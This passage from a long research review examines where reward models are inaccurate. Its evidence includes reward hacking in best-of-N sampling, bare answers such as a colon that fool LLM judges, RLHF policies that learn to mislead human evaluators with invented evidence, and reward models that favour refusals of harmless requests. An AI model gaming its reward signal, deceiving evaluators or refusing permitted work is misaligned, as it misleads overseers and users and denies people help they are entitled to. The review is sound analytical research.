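| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4 samples |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 13 samples |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 18 | 11 | 7.3 | 8.6 | above 10,000 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 70 samples |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 17 | 11 | 5.9 | 4.7 | none |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 | above 2,000 |

Correct answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers under all six reward models, and wrong answers' scores varied more under five. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, whose scores varied more for correct answers. It was also the exception on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, a weaker language model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, wrong answers' scores varied more under all six models. The Skywork model's scores there had a spread of 2.5 for wrong answers and 1.4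 for correct ones.

A wider spread doesn't always matter in practice. When the largest Qwen-based Skywork model scored Pythia-12B's answers, the scores had a spread of 4.4 for correct answers and 4.5 for wrong ones, and the means were 4.4 apart. By the formula, the turnover would lie beyond any number of samples anyone could draw. These figures also summarize whole datasets, while the formula applies to one problem at a time.

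Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and both the higher mean and the narrower spread in 71%. Wrong answers had the wider spread in about 80% of cases, including those where they also had the higher mean. If scores were exactly normal, accuracy would eventually fall towards zero in all of that 80%.

In practice, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples. With the largest Qwen-based Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. In the subset of cases where reward hacking occurred, accuracy with the same model hardly changed up to 512 samples, then fell from 16% to 5% at 8,192. Some decline is expected in such a subset, but its size shows that wrong answers can fill almost all of the top of the score range.

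A wide spread does not necessarily mean many exploits. First, the extra spread may lie at the bottom of the score range. Yano and colleagues also report the ratio of the upper tail to the lower one, and for wrong answers the lower tail was longer in 12 of the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. Second, the spread may reflect real differences in quality rather than error. A good reward model should score an answer with one slip in the last line differently from gibberish, though both are wrong, and correct answers to a mathematics problem have less room to differ.

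Still, the spreads have some predictive value. Yano and colleagues devised a rule that stops sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the estimated turnover has passed. With the Allen AI reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule raised accuracy in the cases with reward hacking from 5.7% to 11.6% and saved 32% of the samples. Overall accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 35.0%, and with the smallest Skywork model it did not rise.

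### Style, empty answers and persuasion

If wrong answers sometimes reach the top of the range, they must have features that reward models overvalue, and style is one of them. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o usually wrote both, so that writing quality would not reveal which was correct. Each response had three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In the hardest comparisons, the incorrect response had the more elaborate style.

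The reward model with the best average, an earlier one from Skywork, was right in 89% of comparisons when style favoured the correct response, 75% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when style favoured the incorrect one. Others near the top did somewhat better when style favoured the incorrect response, scoring up to 56%. On chat, one less accurate reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 84% of the time when both were concise, but only 4% when the incorrect answer was detailed. These scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the best reward models of 2026.

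A reward model can prefer a wrong response while scoring it only slightly higher than a correct one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. The extra length put the wrong response ahead by only 0.18, which is a predicted preference of 54% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

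Empty answers are a clearer case of an exploit, because they have no merit that a judge could reasonably reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies language models that judge whether an answer is correct, often with access to a reference answer. It reports that many strong models accept answers consisting only of an opening phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon. The researchers noticed this when a policy in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings, which its judge kept rewarding. Because such a judge can only accept or reject, these answers receive the highest score available even though they are among the worst possible.

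People can also be fooled by poor responses, and reward models learn from people's choices. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Participants accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 65% after it was trained on the scores of a reward model built for the task. With a general-purpose reward model, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. In a programming task, where the policy earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Training made the policies little or no more accurate, but they learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write programs that were harder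 to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The policy saw passages cut so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from them. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-purpose reward model, a newer language model and full passages, and the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose.

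According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said the missing information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The new experiments covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people, so they don't explain why more wrong answers were accepted in the other two. But they do suggest that the original percentages are a bad estimate of what ordinary training would cause, because a reward model that can check an answer against its source is much less likely to reward a persuasive falsehood.

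### Rare errors and a search in one direction

A reward model's largest errors can be exploits that the starting policy very rarely produces. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.3, about one wrong answer in 17,000 scores above 5, compared with one correct answer in 32,000. If correct and wrong answers are equally common overall, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by almost two to one above 5. But a test on a thousand random answers would probably include none that score that high, and the measured ranking accuracy would be a respectable 73%. This rarity would also explain why Bai and colleagues saw no gap between their two reward models early in training, and why the judges that accepted a colon had seemed reliable enough to use.

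Optimisation exposes these responses because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, and someone eventually notices. The policy also produces less of what the model underrates, so those errors go unseen. The error in response E, the false alarm in the table of seven, is nearly as large as C's, yet best-of-N sampling would not reveal it at any N. The long record of exploits is therefore weak evidence that overrated bad responses involve larger errors than underrated good ones.

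Reward models also make large errors in the other direction, such as the low score for one of the correct answers about Wimbledon. A fair comparison would search for both kinds of error, which none of the studies above did. One way would be to train one policy to write wrong answers with the highest possible scores and another to write correct answers with the lowest.

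## The case that reward models are least accurate about bad and harmful responses

Some harmful responses are much worse than others. An insult and a working recipe for nerve gas are both unacceptable, but preventing the recipe matters far more. A reward model can help developers prevent the worst responses only if it can tell a bad response from a worse one, and some evidence suggests that reward models are especially poor at this.

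Some of the evidence is about responses with low proxy scores. Reward models appear to score poor answers within a narrow range, where their order means little. The rest is about responses with low true quality, and comes mainly from benchmarks on which reward models judge harmlessness less accurately than helpfulness. Evidence about one group doesn't automatically apply to the other, because a harmful response that the reward model misses, such as response D in the table of seven, does not have a low proxy score.

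### Every one-token answer to a question

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked at both ends of the score range. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, including emoji and fragments of computer code. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench's leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model.

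All ten sets of scores had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. The skewness ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, to 1.76. In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token was about three below it. In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, "freedom" scored about six standard deviations above the average, and the lowest-scoring token was just under three below it.

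Most tokens don't answer the question at all, so Christian and colleagues also looked only at words with a known emotional tone, taken from two psychology word lists. One list rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, more positive words scored higher, as expected. But in eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models showed this pattern when "best" replaced "greatest" in the question.

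When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the slope was now steeper among them. The skew remained positive. "Genocide" is a good answer to that question, so these results suggest that reward models are insensitive to differences among answers that don't fit, rather than to unpleasant things as such. The support for this is weaker, however, because only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

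### Narrow scores and wrong scores

A narrow spread of scores can be correct. People have no firm preference between a closing bracket and half a German word as an answer to "what is the greatest thing ever?", so a reward model should score them about equally. Christian and colleagues accept that the skew may be appropriate, because reinforcement learning moves towards high scores, which makes differences at the top matter most.

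Compression shrinks the gaps between scores. If the noise in the scores doesn't shrink with them, responses become harder to rank correctly. The slopes alone can't show whether the noise shrinks.

Christian and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which one they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of zero means the rankings agree on half the pairs.

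| Items compared | Kendall's τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.29 | 65% |
| The 100 that people ranked highest | 0.19 | 60% |
| The 100 that people ranked lowest | 0.08 | 54% |

The models did little better than chance at the bottom of the human ranking. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher.

This is the paper's most direct evidence, since it sorts items by human judgement rather than proxy score. But the difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is small and could be due to chance. With 100 items, one model's τ has a standard error of about 0.07, and the ten models are too similar for averaging to reduce it much. The comparison also doesn't match the gaps between items at the two ends, a problem it shares with the evidence on strong responses. People may rate the worst items closer together, or those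 ratings may be noisier.

The result is also the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found with rubric scores, which were more accurate on weak pairs than on strong ones. But the two tests have little in common. The weak responses in Zhang's experiment were clumsy attempts at a task, and their faults may have been easy to see.

One-word answers are also far from ordinary use, where a reward model scores whole sentences and paragraphs. Christian and colleagues searched for longer sequences with very high or very low scores but did not repeat the tests of emotional tone or human agreement on those sequences.

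### Disagreement about the worst answers

The reward models differed widely in which answers they scored lowest, even when they came from the same developer. The 2-billion-parameter model gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence, slurs and "Hitler", while the 3-billion-parameter model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a trace of training for harmlessness and the second as a trace of training for helpfulness. The two models also differed in which answers they scored highest, with "love" and "wonder" near the top for one and "freedom" and "opportunity" for the other, but all of these are plausible answers.

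A very low score can therefore mean that an answer is offensive or that it is gibberish. Even the smaller model did not distinguish the two. When Christian and colleagues searched for its lowest-scoring three-token answers, they found a meaningless string of code that scored −12.6, whereas no single token, including the most violent words, scored below −9.6. Someone concerned about harm would want the violent words to score lower than the code, though someone concerned only about usefulness might not mind.

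A word's frequency also affected its score. After controlling for emotional tone, more common words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, two for "best" and eight for "worst". This is probably an error, because a word's frequency has no obvious bearing on whether it names the worst thing ever, but the error could occur anywhere in the score range.

### Low scores for identity groups

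Some of the lowest scores went to the names of groups of people. The 3-billion-parameter model scored "homosexuals" at −11.3, lower than "jihadists" at −11.1. On EloEverything, people ranked "Black people" about 200th out of roughly 7,500 items, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The models also ranked references to sex much lower than people did, placing "Human sexual activity" 5,913th, compared with 45th in the human ranking.

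These are false alarms, like response E in the table of seven. They are stronger evidence than the skew that low proxy scores can be badly wrong, because a fall of more than 6,000 places is too large to be a swap between close neighbours. The word "Jews" also appeared in the lowest-scoring short sequences for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A low score is appropriate for the second question, but low scores on both suggest that the word itself lowers the score whatever the question is.

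Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of such groups appear disproportionately often in responses that labelers rejected, so the reward model learns to penalise the names along with the abuse. They note that hate-speech classifiers make a similar mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". The exact ranks deserve little weight, because the name of a group is an odd answer to the question and EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample of the public.

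### Asking for the better response

Labelers usually say which of two responses is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues argue that this may make reward models more sensitive to differences between good responses and less sensitive to differences between bad ones.

One argument comes from an experiment in which people chose between two holidays. One holiday had strong attractions and equally strong drawbacks, and the other was unremarkable in both respects. People tended to pick the first holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel, because the word "prefer" drew their attention to attractions and the word "cancel" drew it to drawbacks. If labelers behave the same way, they may pick whichever of two bad responses has some redeeming feature, even if it is the more dangerous one.

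The argument works only if labelers would sometimes rank two responses differently when asked which is worse instead of which is better. Otherwise the two questions produce identical data, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the winner and the loser. Christian and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to train one reward model on the answers to each question and compare them. The usual practice of asking which response is better also has at least one exception, since labelers for Anthropic's harmlessness data picked the more harmful response.

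### Obvious harms and harmless requests

Benchmarks with full responses show that reward models recognise obvious harms well. RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 284 safety cases with a harmful request, such as how to make a bomb, where a refusal should score higher than an answer from a language model without safety training. In its other 157 safety cases, the request only sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a helpful answer should score higher than a refusal.

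The best reward model overall, from Skywork, was right in 98% of comparisons on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. It was right in only 70% in the chat section, where the worse response contains a factual error. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *RewardBench 2*, which uses four responses per prompt, only one of them right, so random choice scores 25%. The 21 leading models in their table scored between 88% and 97% on safety, compared with 67% to 87% on factual accuracy and 35% to 66% on following precise instructions.

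This is a serious objection to the idea that reward models are generally worst at judging harmful responses. However, a reward model could do well on parts of these tests by always preferring a refusal. It would get every harmful request in RM-Bench right, though every harmless one wrong. It would also do well on safety in RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one response that declines and three that comply.

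Many reward models lean towards refusals. Of the 20 best on RM-Bench, 17 were less accurate on harmless requests than on harmful ones, so they wrongly preferred refusals more often than they wrongly preferred harmful answers. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 97% on harmful requests but 78% on harmless ones. The smaller of two InternLM2 models was especially easy to mislead with style. When the wrong response was the more elaborate one, the model was right 92% of the time on harmful requests but 49% of the time on harmless ones.

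### Harms that need finer judgement

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests finer distinctions. Fourteen language models responded to requests from real users, and GPT-4 scored each response on a five-point scale, for helpfulness if the user wanted help and for harmlessness if the user was trying to elicit something harmful. The benchmark pairs responses to the same request that scored less than 2.5 points apart. Both responses in a pair may be harmless, with one handling the request better. For example, a flat refusal may suit a request about violent crime, but someone who mentions self-harm also needs some compassion.

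The table gives ranking accuracy for the five reward models that appear in both RM-Bench and RMB.

| Reward model | RM-Bench: chat | RM-Bench: harmful requests | RM-Bench: harmless requests | RMB: helpfulness | RMB: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.5% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.1% | 97.6% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 67.0% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 61.7% | 96.4% | 74.5% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
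| Eurus, 7B | 59.9% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 69.3% |
| Tulu 2.5, 13B | 57.4% | 65.0% | 84.9% | 56.2% | 54.5% |

On RM-Bench, four of the five models are much better at recognising obvious harm than at spotting factual errors in chat. On RMB, all five are less accurate about harmlessness than about helpfulness, as are 17 of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, some of which were language models acting as judges. The eight that output a numerical score averaged 74% accuracy on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness.

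Neither bad labels nor smaller score gaps seem to explain that difference. Three people who compared 200 sampled pairs agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time on harmlessness and 75% on helpfulness. Both halves of the benchmark also have the same limit on score gaps and a balanced number of pairs with larger and smaller gaps, although a one-point gap in harmlessness may not mean the same as a one-point gap in helpfulness. One explanation, for some of the judges, is that their own safety rules led them to give neutral verdicts on harmful material.

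Labels probably account for part of the drop in Skywork's model from 98% on obvious harms in RM-Bench to 76% on RMB. In the same human check, people agreed with RMB's harmlessness labels 78% of the time, compared with 89% for those of the original RewardBench, which only contrasts refusals with harmful answers.

Accuracy also varied with the type of harm. The leading models tended to do well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual topics, some exceeded 70% while others did worse than chance. Privacy may be difficult because a harmful request, such as one for someone's home address, can contain no alarming words.

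Zhou and colleagues also report a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best models, the rankings on the two goals had a correlation of −0.57. But picking the ten best by overall score tends to produce a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other.

RMB's results don't show that low proxy scores are unreliable, because the benchmark reports only which response scored higher, and both scores in a pair may be high.

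### Pairs in which both responses are bad

Having reward models choose the less harmful of two harmful responses tests their accuracy at the low end more directly. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found many such pairs in Anthropic's published comparisons. They ran eight reward models with high RewardBench scores on each pair and counted how many agreed with the original human label.

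| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% |

The reward models rarely all contradicted the label on either kind of pair, but they disagreed with one another far more often on harmlessness pairs.

To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people annotate 160 of the pairs, half of them about harmlessness, and let them answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The annotators often chose "both are bad" for harmlessness pairs on which the reward models were split. In 39% of the pairs with that verdict, both responses contained harmful suggestions, and in 36% both were irrelevant or contained misinformation.

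A reward model can give two equally bad responses nearly equal scores, but a count of agreements still takes the higher score as the model's preference, however small the gap. Much of the disagreement may therefore be arbitrary choices between about equally bad responses, which matter little. The serious mistakes would be in pairs where both responses are harmful but one is far more so, and the annotators' four options did not single out those pairs.

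Harmful responses can differ enormously in severity. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), an evaluation of reward models, uses a four-level scale of harm on which a minor harm may be slight personal discomfort and a severe one may involve large-scale casualties. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on a training method for OpenAI's models, grades unsafe responses in a similar way and finds that the new method made them less severe. A score that only separated safe responses from unsafe ones would not have shown that improvement.

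There is little direct evidence on how well reward models rank harms by severity. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) tested language models, not reward models, on a related task. People ranked the harmful outputs among three responses to each prompt, with no ties allowed. The paper concludes that language models cannot yet do the same ("We are Not There Yet").

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tried to teach a reward model about severity. Their model takes a set of safety rules as input along with each response. For a category such as violence, a language model listed specific kinds of violation, sorted them by severity and wrote several versions of the rules, ranging from one that banned nearly everything on the list to one that banned only the worst violations. Looser wording did not always make a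 classifier flag fewer responses, so the researchers kept a pair of versions only if they were statistically confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95% of what the more lenient one flagged. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, they agreed with the intended order in 85%.

Training on these pairs improved the reward model's calibration, which suggests that it had not learned enough about severity from ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels. But each pair applied two sets of rules to the same response, so Jiang and colleagues taught the model to judge how strict a rule is, which is not quite the same as judging which of two harmful responses would do more damage.

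## The case that errors follow the training data rather than the score

Reward models look least accurate at the top of the range in some experiments and at the bottom in others. Both results could be correct if errors are largest wherever the training data held few informative comparisons. A reward model would then be unreliable at the top of the range if its training data contained few strong responses, and at the bottom if it contained few harmful ones.

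### How much a comparison reveals about a score

The Bradley-Terry formula gives this view some support. Suppose a reference response has a known score, and labelers compare a new response with it. If they prefer the new response with probability p, each comparison carries p(1 − p) of Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. After n comparisons, the standard error of the new response's score (the typical size of the mistake in estimating it) is about

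1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

| Gap between the two scores | Labelers prefer the better response | Information per comparison | Standard error after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 |

The formula gives the same result when p and 1 − p are swapped, so the score of a response four points below the reference is exactly as hard to estimate as the score of one four points above. Because of this symmetry, the formula alone can't explain why Christian and colleagues found scores bunched together at the low end.

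A wide gap between two responses is hard to measure because the estimate depends on how often labelers pick the weaker one, which they rarely do. At a gap of four points, they pick it fewer than two times in 100. A set of 100 comparisons would have about a one-in-six chance of containing no such picks, in which case the data would set no upper limit on the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 1,400 comparisons.

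Labelers can measure the difference between two responses with far fewer comparisons when the responses are close in score. If two excellent responses are each about four points above the reference, and labelers compare each one with the reference 50 times, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.5 points. If labelers compare the two directly 100 times, it is 0.2 points. The same holds for two terrible responses. Close pairs, which reward models rank least accurately, are therefore also the most informative ones to label.

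Pairs of two very good or two very bad responses are scarce. If quality were normally distributed and the two responses in each pair were independent, only about 23 of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's first collection would have both responses more than two standard deviations above average, and about 23 would have both that far below.

A score can be uncertain even when the preference it predicts is not. If two responses' scores differ by 4, and that gap shifts by 0.75 in either direction, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred stays between 96% and 99%. The error matters more in reinforcement learning, which uses the score itself.

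A reward model also doesn't estimate each response separately, because what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, extend the calculation to this case. They treat the score as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. If d is the difference between the features of two responses, the total information about the weights is

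I = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

A pair is therefore useful only if its outcome is uncertain and its responses differ in their features. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs to label, and methods from classical experimental design, which consider both factors, gave the best and most stable results.

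For a new pair, the variance of the estimated score difference is dᵀI⁻¹d. It grows as the two responses differ more in directions that the training pairs covered poorly, regardless of whether their scores are high or low. Suppose the data determine the value of one feature to within 0.1 points per unit. The error is then up to 0.3 points for responses three units apart and up to 2 points for responses 20 units apart. As with exploits, people are likely to notice the error only if the reward model overvalues the feature, because the policy then produces more of it.

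The calculation covers only random error from having too few labels. It leaves out mistakes that most labelers share and qualities that the network cannot represent.

### Harmlessness data with few good replies

Anthropic's 2022 project provides a natural experiment because Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data in opposite ways. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two responses and continued the conversation from it. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, picked the more harmful response, and continued from that one.

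Asking people to pick the more harmful response instead of the better one makes no difference to what the reward model learns from a single pair, but it did affect the rest of the conversation. Each harmlessness conversation became more harmful as it went on, so after the first turn the data contained little guidance on what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their later collections didn't fill the gap, as the second had 2,000 harmlessness comparisons against 52,000 for helpfulness, and the third had no harmlessness comparisons.

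When a policy was trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, its helpfulness scores stayed within the range common in the data, but its harmlessness scores drifted into the upper tail, where there was little data. Policies from this stage recommended therapy whenever users showed the slightest displeasure.

This fits the view well, but thin data may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more harmlessness data to fill out the tail, but noted that a plain refusal might already be the least harmful reply, which would make it easy to learn and hard to improve on. In that case the reward model judged harmlessness correctly, and the mistake was giving it so much weight. They also partly fixed the problem without adding harmlessness data, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

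The same project offers a hint that reward models are also unreliable on unfamiliar weak responses. Nearly all the comparisons used responses from 52-billion-parameter models. When Bai and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train much smaller policies, some runs became unstable. They thought this was probably because small models write responses unlike any in the training data. Those responses were presumably worse than the familiar ones.

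### Fresh comparisons from the latest policy

For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues tested whether collecting more high-scoring data would make their reward models more reliable at high scores, as this view implies. They believed that a lack of such data had made the models less reliable there and explained why accuracy fell as they raised the score threshold. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this process for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

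This should work because, if the average response improves by two standard deviations and the spread stays the same, half of the new responses lie above the level that only 2% reached before. About a quarter of the new pairs then have both responses above that level, up from one in 2,000.

The new policies were better, but they had also benefited from more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the first collection and another on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three collections. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

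The two runs differed in their prompts as well as their comparisons, because each policy trained partly on prompts from its own reward model's data. Bai and colleagues also warned that their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better as well as fresher. The experiment measured the quality of the policy, not the reward model's accuracy at different scores.

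*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaced human labelers with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, which kept label quality constant. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters trained on the labeled pairs.

In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each time from the original model kept a positive gold score at that divergence, even when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 instructions. The first round used the same amount of data, so this again points to the data's source. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best.

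Wolf and colleagues also tracked the mismatch between the proxy and gold scores during training. In every round, the mismatch fell as the policy's responses became more like those in the latest data, then rose again as the policy moved beyond them. This pattern was sharpest in the first round. If errors depended only on how good a response was, there would be no reason for the mismatch to start rising where the policy moved beyond the data.

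### Reward models that agree on test data

When the training data don't determine a score, it should depend on random differences between training runs, so reward models trained on the same comparisons should give different scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. At each size, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text used for training. They then trained five reward models per task from each language model, again with different seeds.

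The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. For helpfulness, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. They agreed much less when choosing among a policy's responses. Two reward models built on different language models picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning also lowered the correlation between their rankings, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

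Some of these results could occur even if errors were equally large everywhere. Two equally noisy reward models will often pick different winners from 16 similar responses, and each will overrate its own pick, because choosing the highest score favours responses with errors that raise their scores. The correlation could also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike.

The policies' new habits are harder to explain this way. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were in list form, so labelers had shown no clear preference for lists. Yet after reinforcement learning with some of the reward models, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. On a summarisation task, summaries grew to twice their original length, though the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

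Combining five reward models into an ensemble didn't prevent this, because they shared the same mistake. Ensembles did improve best-of-N. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. But reward models can agree and still be wrong where they have no data, so their disagreement gives only a lower bound on the error there. The two reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on separate halves of their data had the same limitation, since they shared a starting language model.

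### Disagreement at different levels of quality

Researchers can look for errors across the quality range by checking where the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Some of this disagreement occurs on ordinary test data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten identically trained reward models gave different scores to the same responses in RewardBench's chat, safety and reasoning sections.

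In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared disagreement between reward models with true quality. They trained two reward models, differing only in random seed, on comparisons labelled by a larger gold model. For ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was only −0.05. They then trained another policy to write responses that the first reward model scored above average and the second scored as low as possible. For these responses, the correlation was −0.70, so the models tended to disagree more about worse responses.

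This is the most direct evidence that proxy score alone does not determine the error, because the first reward model gave similar scores to both sets of responses. For each new prompt, the adversarial policy wrote four responses, and Bukharin and colleagues kept the one on which the two models disagreed most. Every response they kept had an above-average proxy score and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. An ordinary response with the same proxy score would very rarely have a gold score that low.

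The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A correlation near zero means that disagreement doesn't rise or fall steadily with quality, but disagreement could still be high at both ends and low in the middle, as the information calculation predicts. The −0.70 is partly a product of the design, because Bukharin and colleagues selected responses that the second model scored low. That model had learned from the gold model's labels, so its low scores would tend to go with low gold scores.

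To repair the reward model, they added only about 1,000 pairs to the training data, with the adversarial response labeled as the worse one, and trained a new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, and reinforcement learning could run three times as long without reward hacking. The new reward model may still be open to other kinds of attack.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three policies with increasingly strict limits on how far each could move from its starting model. The policy with the strictest limit produced the responses closest to the average of the reward models' training data, but three reward models disagreed most about those responses. With only three policies, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Distance from the average is also a poor measure of how well the training data covered the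 responses, since the data were general conversations and the responses were solutions to school mathematics problems.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in this view. Without an independent measure of how well the training data cover an input, anyone can blame any error on thin data after the fact.

One way around this is to change a response's form but not its quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. In the original mathematics items, the correct solution always boxes its final answer, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered ranking accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the additional errors must come from the format. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it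 more robust to other kinds of change, and roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat items.

### Strong responses from another model

If a shortage of strong responses were the only problem, a developer could fix it by adding responses from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with medical questions. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs of responses, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better one, and then trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each reward model. They evaluated the resulting policies by how often GPT-4.1 preferred them to Qwen3-8B, and by their scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts.

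| Source of the pairs | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

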